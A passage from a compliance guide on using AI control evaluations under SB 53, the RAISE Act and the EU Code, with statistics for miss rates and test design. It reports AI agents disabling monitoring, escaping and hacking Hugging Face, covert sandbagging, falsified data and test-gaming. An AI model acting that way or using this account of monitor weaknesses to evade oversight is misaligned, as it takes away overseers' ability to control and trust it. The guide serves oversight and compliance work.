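Control evaluations fit the last of these best, because the testers have the model attempt it. They are also relevant to cyberattacks and other crimes, which count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A developer might argue that its coding model doesn't meet that condition because engineers review its work. That argument would be weak if a control evaluation had shown that reviewers missed 6 of the 10 sabotage attempts that reached them.

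SB 53's harm threshold excludes much of what a control evaluation would normally test. A model that switches off security logging without anyone noticing has evaded control, but SB 53 covers this only if it could cause mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. The EU Code's definition of loss of control contains no such figure. Evaluators who want their result to count in California should therefore document how the tested outcome could lead to a catastrophe. This is easier for a company whose code runs in hospitals or payment systems than for one that makes a photo app.

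Under the definition, property can be intangible, so destroyed data may count, but a fall in a company's share value does not. The statute also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion would rarely help a developer whose model wrote the harmful code.

### The ten subjects of a framework

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Large frontier developers must describe in this framework how they approach ten subjects.

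| Subject | What a control evaluation could contribute |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Little until a standard for the method exists |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Little, since capability evaluations answer this question |
| Mitigations based on the results of the threshold assessments | Evidence of whether the mitigations work |
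| Review of assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use | A result for the people who make the decision |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | A test that an outsider can run or check |
| Updates to the framework and the criteria that trigger them | A possible trigger, such as a rise in the miss rate |
| Cybersecurity of unreleased model weights | A test of whether the model could copy its weights out |
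| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | A check on how quickly staff notice an attempt |
| Internal governance to ensure that these processes happen | A record of who ordered the test and acted on it |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | Direct evidence of whether the model could defeat oversight |

The closest match is internal use, which under the statute includes "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A control evaluation measures how often a model succeeds when it tries to circumvent these mechanisms. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

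A large developer must address the risk of its models evading oversight, because SB 53 penalizes a failure to publish a "compliant document". But it can do so without promising a control evaluation. For example, it could explain that it trains its models not to evade oversight and runs propensity evaluations to check. That describes an approach to the risk, even if it is a poor one for a model that can hide its behaviour.

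The framework must explain how the developer reviews "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It therefore makes sense for a developer that relies on monitoring to schedule its control evaluation before that decision. But the statute does not define "extensively", so a developer could call a model's months of work on internal code a pilot. A developer would do better to define the term in its framework, for example as any access that lets the model change live systems.

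The clause on model weights is a less certain basis for using control evaluations, because it covers unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties" without specifying whether an AI model can be a party. The EU Code avoids this ambiguity by naming AI models as possible insiders. In California, a test of whether a model could copy its own weights is therefore easier to justify as part of the assessment of internal use.

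### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 does not require any particular test, pass mark or minimum quality of safeguards. It also leaves the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the developer, referring to those "used by the large frontier developer". A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier frontier-model bill that the governor vetoed.

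The agencies the law relies on also have little power over the quality of developers' frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, cannot approve a framework or send it back for improvement. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the statute each year, but only on which models and developers it should cover.

A court could still find some minimum standard in the text. The legislature directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and a framework must contain protocols to mitigate risk as well as assess it. On this reading, a framework with only one sentence about taking safety seriously would fail because it contained no protocol. But the clause's main verb is "describes", and the legislature stated that it intended to create transparency, so a developer that accurately described weak safeguards would probably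 comply.

### Summaries of internal-use assessments

A large frontier developer must give the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. The statute does not require the office's consent to that schedule.

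A control evaluation of an internal coding model would usually count as an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use if the tested outcome could lead to a catastrophe. A developer that runs one voluntarily must then summarise it for the state. The requirement to summarise "any" such assessment does not oblige a developer to carry one out, so under this clause alone, a developer that never tested its safeguards would have nothing to summarise. The developer's framework partly addresses this, because it must describe how the developer assesses internal-use risk, and the developer must follow that description.

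SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain. The public report that accompanies a newly released model must summarise both the risk assessments and their results, whereas the internal-use clause mentions only the assessment. It would still be risky for a developer to report that it had tested its monitoring but leave out the miss rate, because the omission could mislead the office, especially if the result was bad.

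A developer has less reason to soften a bad result in these summaries than in a public document, because the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and the summaries are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. For a model used only inside the company, the summary may also be the only account of a control evaluation that outsiders receive, because a developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to third parties.

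But the office may do little with an internal-use summary. The act requires the office to review incident reports but does not require it to review these summaries. It also allows the office and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other authorities, but does not mention the summaries. A summary that showed a high miss rate might therefore never reach the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties under the act.

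The Attorney General has other ways to get information, but they can be slow. Rob Bonta announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that he had subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. Six weeks later, the state alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted descriptions of selected incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

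### How a voluntary test becomes binding

SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework commits it to running a control evaluation before a model gets access to live systems, giving the model that access without the evaluation is a violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as a disclosure law in its title, which fits most of the act but understates this duty.

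The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, but the statute has no rule for counting violations. If a developer promised a control evaluation every quarter for each of four models and ran none for a year, a court might find one broken promise or sixteen missed tests, so the maximum penalty could be anywhere from $1 million to $16 million.

The developer can also withdraw the promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute imposes no waiting period, so a developer could apparently drop the test, give the model access the same day and publish the change up to 30 days later. Until then, however, it would be acting against its published framework, and it would need dated internal records to show that the change came first, because a later amendment would not excuse a test it had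 already skipped.

SB 53 separately prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also must not make such statements about how it has implemented or complied with its framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, but the act preserves remedies under other laws.

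These prohibitions are not limited to statements in formal compliance documents, so they can apply to claims about a control evaluation that the framework never promised. For example, a developer might announce on its website that its safeguards stop 97% of sabotage attempts, based on the invented test with 6 misses in 200. The claim may be accurate when published. If the developer then switches to a stronger model and leaves the claim up, it could become misleading because readers will assume that it describes the current system.

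The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement "was reasonable under the circumstances". If an executive sincerely believes that the company's monitoring is robust but has never had it tested, good faith is easier to show than reasonableness. A record of a well-run control evaluation would help show both, provided the public claim went no further than the result.

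SB 53's whistleblower protections make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes a control evaluation's red team. A developer may not prevent these employees from reporting a violation of the act to the Attorney General, or retaliate if they do. A large developer must also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. A tester who saw the developer publish a lower miss rate than the team had measured could use either route.

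### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An early allegation under SB 53 concerned this duty of developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, introduced a coding model designed for long tasks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes it as the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. That designation triggers additional safeguards. The safeguards described in *Cyber Safety*, such as training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, mainly address misuse by people.

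The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that the framework also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour such as deceiving the developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

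OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and cited a clarification in the model's safety report. According to the report, the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI concluded from proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

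Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was not ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

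The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no official finding on the allegation had become public, and no regulator or court had decided what the framework required.

The dispute was about whether OpenAI had to have safeguards, and nobody asked what their miss rate would have been. On OpenAI's reading, the duty depended on how long the model could work alone, which the company had to evaluate using proxies. A framework that required a control evaluation for any model with high cyber capability would have removed that dependence.

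The argument resumed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that this met the long-range autonomy condition and asked where the safeguards were. Different models carried out the attack, so it did not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had met the condition in February. But it made the condition a poor reason to omit misalignment safeguards on the newer models.

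Several experts also thought that these models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But Johnston pointed out that the threshold referred to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI chose the framework's terms, and Nolan described it as a voluntary commitment, but SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026.

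### Do vague commitments pay?

A developer could conclude from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that it should promise as little as possible, because a framework that refers only to "appropriate oversight" is hard to violate. If the framework promises a particular test before a particular decision, the Attorney General can check whether the developer kept that promise. Johnston himself described SB 53 as setting a low floor, under which a company picks its own plan and can change it as long as it does not break the plan or lie about it.

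The fines alone give developers some incentive to use vague wording, but not a strong one. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold. Unless a court counted many violations, the lawsuit and the publicity would matter more than the fine. Vague wording does not reliably prevent either. OpenAI had to publicly defend its reading of an unclear sentence, and a court told to construe the act liberally might prefer the stricter reading.

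A vague framework also gives a developer little protection from laws that do not depend on the framework. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state claims that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. Neither claim uses SB 53's penalty clause, but the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support an Unfair Competition Law claim.

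The allegations are about the kinds of safeguard that a control evaluation would test. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to have robust monitoring and secure test environments, failed to follow its own internal policies, and missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

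The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The claims were untested when filed and may fail. A developer facing a suit like this would still need evidence that its safeguards worked, or at least that it had good reason to think so, because a cautious framework alone cannot protect it.

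A compliance lead can write a specific commitment without guaranteeing a particular result. For the internal coding model, the developer could promise to run a control evaluation before the model can change live systems, and to keep that access off if the miss rate exceeds 1% until a named executive has approved it in writing and recorded the reasons. This is more practical than promising that "the miss rate will stay below 1%", which is clear but could put the developer in breach after one unlucky test. A promise such as "we monitor our models appropriately" would withstand most challenges but provide little evidence.

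An outsider can check whether the developer kept that last promise, and the developer can still use its judgement after a bad result. The promise's weakness is that the executive might approve everything. SB 53 would not prevent this, but an investigator could see from the written reasons how the company had made its decisions.

### What changes under New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shares so much of California's wording, including the prohibition on false statements, that a control evaluation designed for one state will usually suit the other. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, S8828, as printed in January 2026, differs from SB 53 in a few ways that affect how a developer should use the evaluation's result.

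| Clause | California | New York | Effect on control evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describe how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject | New York is less likely to accept a general reference to monitoring |
| Timing of internal-use summaries | Three months, or a reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Three months, or a reasonable schedule that the office agrees to | The developer cannot lengthen the interval alone |
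| Sharing of summaries | No express power to pass them on | The office may share them and must consider sending them to the Attorney General | A high miss rate can reach the official who sues |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Skipping promised tests repeatedly costs more |
| Staff who report violations | Protection within the act | No equivalent within the act | Testers have less protection if they expose a hidden result |
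| Territory | No territorial limit in the act | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | A developer must know where its internal models run |

The words "in detail" and "handles" matter most to a developer drafting its framework. "Handles" implies taking action, whereas a company could "approach" a risk just by having a policy about it. A New York framework should therefore explain who reviews the model's code, what the monitor covers and how the developer knows that the review and monitoring work. A control evaluation is a good way to show that they work. However, the act does not require strong evidence of this, and a developer could comply by describing a weak review process in detail.

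New York's demand for detail could also lead to stricter enforcement in California. Most developers will probably publish one framework for both states, and California would then require them to keep any specific promise they added for New York. A developer could avoid this by publishing two frameworks, but it would then have to explain why it tells New Yorkers more about the same safeguards.

New York has a stronger process for internal-use summaries than California because the same office sets the schedule and can send the results to the Attorney General, who enforces the law. A developer that reports a 10% miss rate in New York should expect the Attorney General to see it. This may make developers more candid, since a misleading summary would be riskier, but it may also discourage some from running a test the law does not require.

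New York's printed bill appears to cite the wrong section in exempting these summaries from public disclosure. The exemption covers a report of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the correct section. The intention in New York seems clear, and a court would probably respect it. Still, a developer that includes sensitive details of its safeguards in a summary should mark them as confidential rather than rely on the exemption alone.

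New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership and contact details and need not include safety evidence, but it must name a person responsible for answering the authorities' inquiries. That person should know where the control evaluation records are.

### Federal law

Federal law could override, or "preempt", either statute. SB 53 has a clause saying that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The RAISE Act has no such clause, but this makes little difference because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law under the US Constitution.

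Federal officials have tried more than once to restrict state AI laws. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission published an inquiry suggesting it would try to use its regulatory powers to preempt them, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). An inquiry gathers comments and does not itself override state laws. About a year later, Attorney General Bonta counted three federal attempts to prevent state regulation of AI and said he was still defending California's laws. The major AI companies have since signed a White House agreement on responsible development, but NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding, so it cannot displace a statute.

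Neither the inquiry nor the agreement displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The November lawsuit's claims rest on general state law, so it does not show whether SB 53 would survive a federal challenge. A new federal statute or agency rule could quickly change the legal position, so a compliance lead should check for one before each filing.

Both states also let their offices accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own. A developer using the federal standard would still have to follow its framework, send internal-use summaries and avoid misleading statements, which are the duties that matter most for control evaluations. SB 53 also makes an exception where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract barred disclosure of tests on a model built for the government, the exception might excuse the developer from publishing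 those results, but not from testing the safeguards on its other models as it promised in its framework.

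## Designing a control evaluation that meets the legal standard of rigour

A low miss rate can come from strong safeguards or from a weak test, and the number alone does not show which. Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice sets quality rules for model evaluations. The American statutes set none, so the Code is the most useful specification under any of the four laws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

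In Zacherl's copy of the Code, Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed the same three criteria, plus portability, for EU evaluations when no quality standards existed. Appendix 3.2 adds rules on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, and Appendix 3.4 covers the test team.

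| Rule | What it demands | What an assessor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity (3.1) | Results as accurate as the test setting allows, without flaws of method that undermine them | A test plan dated before the first run, and a log of every run, including discarded ones |
| External validity (3.1) | Results that can stand in for behaviour outside the test | A list of the ways in which the test differed from real work |
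| Reproducibility (3.1) | Consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Stored attempts, code, and exact versions of the model and monitor; ideally a second team's results |
| Elicitation (3.2) | State-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model | What the team tried in order to strengthen the attempts, and how much each change added |
| Team (3.4) | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk | The testers' experience, including their knowledge of the systems under attack |
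| Access, time and resources (3.4) | Adequate model access, information, computing power and staff; 20 business days or more for most evaluations | A calendar, a record of access, and any requests that the developer refused |

These rules fit capability evaluations most naturally, so evaluators have to adapt some of them.

### Choosing the harmful outcomes

The natural starting point for a control evaluation is the set of risk scenarios that a signatory must already write under Measure 2.2. For a model that writes internal code, these might include switching off security logging, altering the scripts that train the next model, and copying weights out of secure storage.

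OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied a model released in September 2026, describes a test with a similar list. The model works on a real coding task in a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems while also carrying out a hidden sabotage task, such as disabling monitoring, transferring protected weights or deploying an unapproved version of a model. A program then inspects the reconstructed services to determine whether the sabotage succeeded. Grading by program suits a legal file because two assessors who rerun it will get the same answer. Where people do the grading, the Code's glossary suggests hiding from them which condition they are judging, or reporting how often they agree.

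An evaluation needs to count attempts and successes separately for each outcome it tests. If a team makes 280 attempts to compromise security logging and 20 to steal weights, the combined success rate will mostly reflect the logging attempts. An assessor should compare the tested outcomes with the scenarios in the developer's risk assessment and ask about any scenario that has no test.

Measure 3.2 also requires some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The team should reserve time for this and exclude the results from the miss rate, because it chooses these attempts as it goes along and they are not drawn from any defined set. If an attempt succeeds, the team should add that outcome to the list and test it properly.

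### Choosing the model that plays the adversary

The Code's glossary defines "model" to include the most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. The choice of version can change a control evaluation's result a lot, because a released version may refuse to attack.

Suppose the team in the invented test with 6 misses gave the model 200 instructions to sabotage code. The model refused 50, and another 90 attempts were too clumsy to work even without safeguards. The remaining 60 could have done damage, and 6 of those got through. The miss rate is 10% of the dangerous attempts, but the developer could still report 3% by dividing by all 200 instructions. An assessor should ask how many instructions the model refused, how many attempts would have worked without safeguards, and which number the developer used as the denominator. Running the same attempts with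 the safeguards switched off, in an isolated copy of the system, shows how many would have worked.

Appendix 3.4 helps here because it entitles evaluators, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. It also requires enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that artificially lower the results. OpenAI faced a milder form of the refusal problem. Its new model rarely attacked a planted target on its own, so the company instructed it to attack to see whether a monitor would notice.

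The model version with the fewest safeguards may be a weaker adversary than the released version if it lacks later training that made the released model better at long tasks. A careful team tests both and uses whichever gets more sabotage past the controls.

Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum requirements for elicitation. The first is that evaluators at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model, which is of little use for loss of control because nobody is misusing the model in that scenario. A reasonable equivalent is that the adversary should be at least as capable as the strongest model the developer plans to run behind these safeguards. The second is that the test match the expected use, including the model's tools and its scaffolding (the software that lets it work through long tasks), and this applies directly to loss of control.

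Existing practice is only a partial guide. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reported methods with Appendix 3.2. Those methods include giving a model more computing time in tests of cyber and weapons-related capabilities. Evaluators can use such techniques in a control evaluation, but they also have to show that the techniques improved the model's ability to get past safeguards, which is a different skill from solving the task.

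A model might also underperform deliberately, and OpenAI tested whether it could detect this. It told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch GPT-6 Astra underperforming covertly.

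The model was following instructions, so the result shows an ability, not a tendency. Even so, a developer cannot prove that a model is trying its hardest by reading its reasoning and finding nothing suspicious. A better check is to have skilled people attempt the same sabotage. If they succeed in 8% of attempts and the model in 2%, the model may be less capable or may be holding back. The developer does not need to know which, as long as it relies on the 8% figure.

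### How much effort the test team gets

Under Appendix 3.4, a suitable tester might have a PhD or equivalent experience, have designed a widely used evaluation method, or have worked in the field for three years. The appendix accepts equivalent experience where a field is new, as AI control is. It also requires knowledge of the specific risk. For internal coding, at least one tester should know the company's code and how its engineers review changes.

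The team also needs to know how the safeguards work. A model that has written code in a company for months may have learned a lot about who reviews what, and testers without that knowledge are weaker opponents than the model.

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, but actual tests can be much shorter. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. In one of Apollo's tests, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still believed that low rates of misbehaviour in its testing were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because time was short and the model often recognised the tests.

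Spending only three days on this evaluation does not by itself prove a breach, because it was a propensity evaluation, it was only one part of the testing before release, and the Code gives 20 days as an example. But a developer that offered a three-day control evaluation as its main evidence would have to explain why so little time was enough.

Giving qualified testers enough time doesn't guarantee that they test the safeguards well. One way the developer can check is to weaken one safeguard without telling the testers and see whether their success rate rises. If it doesn't, their failure to defeat the full safeguards is little evidence that those safeguards work. The Code's glossary supports this check by listing varying the strength of mitigations among the ways to demonstrate internal validity.

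The dates of the misses also matter. If all 6 came in the first week and three more weeks of work produced none, the team had probably run out of ideas that worked. If 4 came in the last two days, the team was still improving when it stopped, and the true miss rate against a persistent adversary is likely to be higher than the measured rate.

### How closely the tasks match real work

External validity requires results that can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The glossary suggests that developers document the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real one. A candid list of differences is more persuasive than a claim that the test was realistic, because an assessor can judge which differences matter.

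Developers can also measure how realistic an evaluation is. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would behave as a coding agent inside the company by replaying 54,218 past tasks and letting the new model continue each one. It then showed another model pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. This judge chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time. It would choose a perfect simulation about 50% of the time, so a few differences remained visible.

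Small details of the setting can have large effects. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on the same model, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute was measuring what the model tends to do, but the results of a control evaluation also depend on the instructions. If the test instructions are stricter or clearer than the ones engineers write on a normal day, the result will not represent the company's normal use of the model.

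How long a test runs also matters. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that, in a November 2026 paper, Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. Sabotage spread over a week of small code changes may be harder for reviewers to spot than a single bad change, and a test with only single changes would leave it out. The same article describes OpenAI testing its monitoring against recorded and simulated incidents. A developer's own incidents are a good source of realistic tasks.

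The test should give human reviewers their usual workload and deadlines, and attacks should be rare enough that reviewers do not start to expect them. It should also report false alarms, because a monitor that flags every change has a miss rate of zero but is useless. If engineers submit 10,000 honest changes a week and the monitor flags 5% of them, someone has to read 500 false alerts, and the developer will soon be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. The miss rate is therefore useful evidence only if it is measured at the sensitivity the developer will use in practice.

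### How many runs

The Code lists "large enough sample sizes" and statistical power among the ways to show internal validity, but gives no figure for either. The developer can calculate the sample size it needs from the claim it wants to make.

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of getting through and that the attempts are independent. The chance of no misses in n attempts is then (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

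(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no misses in 300 runs, the upper bound on the miss rate, p, is 0.99%. If the true miss rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such tests would have no misses. As a quick check, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. When some attempts get through, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of that many misses or fewer is 5%.

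| Runs | Misses | Observed miss rate | Upper bound (one-sided, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 3% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 400 | 4 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |

The difference between the last two columns matters to anyone who writes a limit into a framework. If a developer promises to withhold access when "the miss rate exceeds 1%" and then records 4 misses in 400 runs, it is within the limit if "miss rate" means the observed rate, but over the limit if it means the upper bound. To get the upper bound below 1%, the developer needs 299 runs with no misses, 473 with one or 628 with two.

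Lower bounds on the miss rate require many more runs. A bound of 0.1% takes about 2,995 runs without a miss. That may be practical if software does all the monitoring. If an engineer spends 15 minutes on each attempt, review takes about 750 hours, not counting the honest tasks that the attacks should be hidden among. A developer that claims a miss rate of one in a thousand for a process with human review should expect questions about the number of runs.

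Good safeguards can also fail a small test through bad luck. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit in the example, only about 22% of tests with 299 runs will produce no misses. A developer that expects to be close to its limit should plan a larger test that allows a few misses.

Repeating a small test until it comes out clean is the wrong solution. If the true miss rate is 1%, a single 299-run test has about a 5% chance of coming out clean, but a developer that runs ten of these tests has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result. An assessor needs the dated plan and the full log because nobody outside the company can otherwise tell whether a clean result came from the first test or the tenth.

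The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which repeated attempts often are not. In one of its tests of deliberate underperformance, OpenAI used 50 coding tasks with three samples of each. A second sample of the same task usually adds less information than a new task would. For example, a team might repeat 30 attack plans ten times each and record no misses. In the extreme case where every repetition of a plan would always end the same way, the team has effectively made 30 attempts, and the upper bound is 9.5%, not 1%. An assessor should ask for the number of distinct attempts as well as the number of runs.

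Small samples are also a problem when the developer's argument depends on one particular safeguard. In the earlier example, only 10 of 200 attempts reached the human reviewers, who missed 6. With so few attempts, the upper bound for the reviewers' miss rate is 85%. Rerunning the whole test would add only a few more cases. The team should send a separate set of attempts to the reviewers without passing them through the monitor first.

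If a second team repeats the test and gets 12 misses in 200 instead of 6, chance alone could easily explain the gap. Reproducibility should therefore require different testers to get a compatible range, not the same number. For an exact repeat, the developer needs to store the original attempts and the exact version of the monitor, since either may change within weeks.

### Why the bound covers only the attacks tried

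The calculation treats the test attempts as a random sample of everything the model might try, but the testers chose them. If they used ten kinds of sabotage and none got through in 300 runs, the 1% bound applies only to that mixture. An eleventh kind that nobody thought of might succeed every time. Running the same ten kinds 2,995 times would reduce the bound to 0.1% without making the eleventh any less likely to work.

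An average can also hide a weakness that the team did find. Suppose the 400 attempts with 4 misses included 20 attempts of each of 20 kinds, and all 4 misses came from one kind. The overall miss rate is 1%, but the rate for that kind is 20%. A model that learned which kind worked could use it every time, and about 20% of its attempts would be missed. In the file, the team should therefore report misses by kind and explain how it chose the kinds and what it left out.

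OpenAI attached a similar warning to its own clean results. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted targets on its own initiative, but the company noted that the test covered two planted services in unusually difficult exercises and did not show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. Tests that do find misbehaviour also have limits. OpenAI now uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour in its models, and RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports the company's caution that the agents' findings depend on their access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

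More runs cannot close this gap. A developer can narrow it with a more varied team, more time and open-ended testing, and should leave a margin of safety for whatever remains.

### When the model recognises the test

Models increasingly notice that they are being tested, and this can change what they do. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that such awareness had already influenced the results of behavioural tests of alignment. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested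 to nearly the American level within a few months.

Most people worry that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested, and there is some evidence for this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes adding one line to a task to tell Anthropic's model that it was in a benchmark. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice called the work very tentative.

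A larger comparison found the opposite. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

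Success rates varied widely with what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers cautioned that the test tasks matched the real ones only roughly and that six models are a small sample. Still, the result makes it hard to correct for awareness of being tested with a simple adjustment, because the error can go in either direction.

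Even when the testers supply the harmful intent, a model that recognises the test might hold back, or it might attack more carelessly than it would if the consequences were real, which would make it easier to catch. If the monitor is also an AI model, it may recognise the test too and become more vigilant than it is in ordinary use.

An assessor can ask for two comparisons. The first compares the miss rate when the model's reasoning mentioned a test with the rate when it did not. OpenAI did something similar in its coding simulation. GPT-6 Astra drew 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed signs of test awareness, so the awareness they expressed did not explain the improvement. In the second comparison, the team tells the model it is in a test, as in the Fable experiment, and checks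 whether the miss rate changes. If it changes a lot, the developer should be reluctant to rely on the original figure. Neither comparison detects a model that recognises the test without mentioning it.

Realistic tasks help, but a developer has to keep updating them. Infobae reports that OpenAI has warned that an environment which seems real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next, even when it is based on real conversations.

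### Testing the safeguards that staff will rely on

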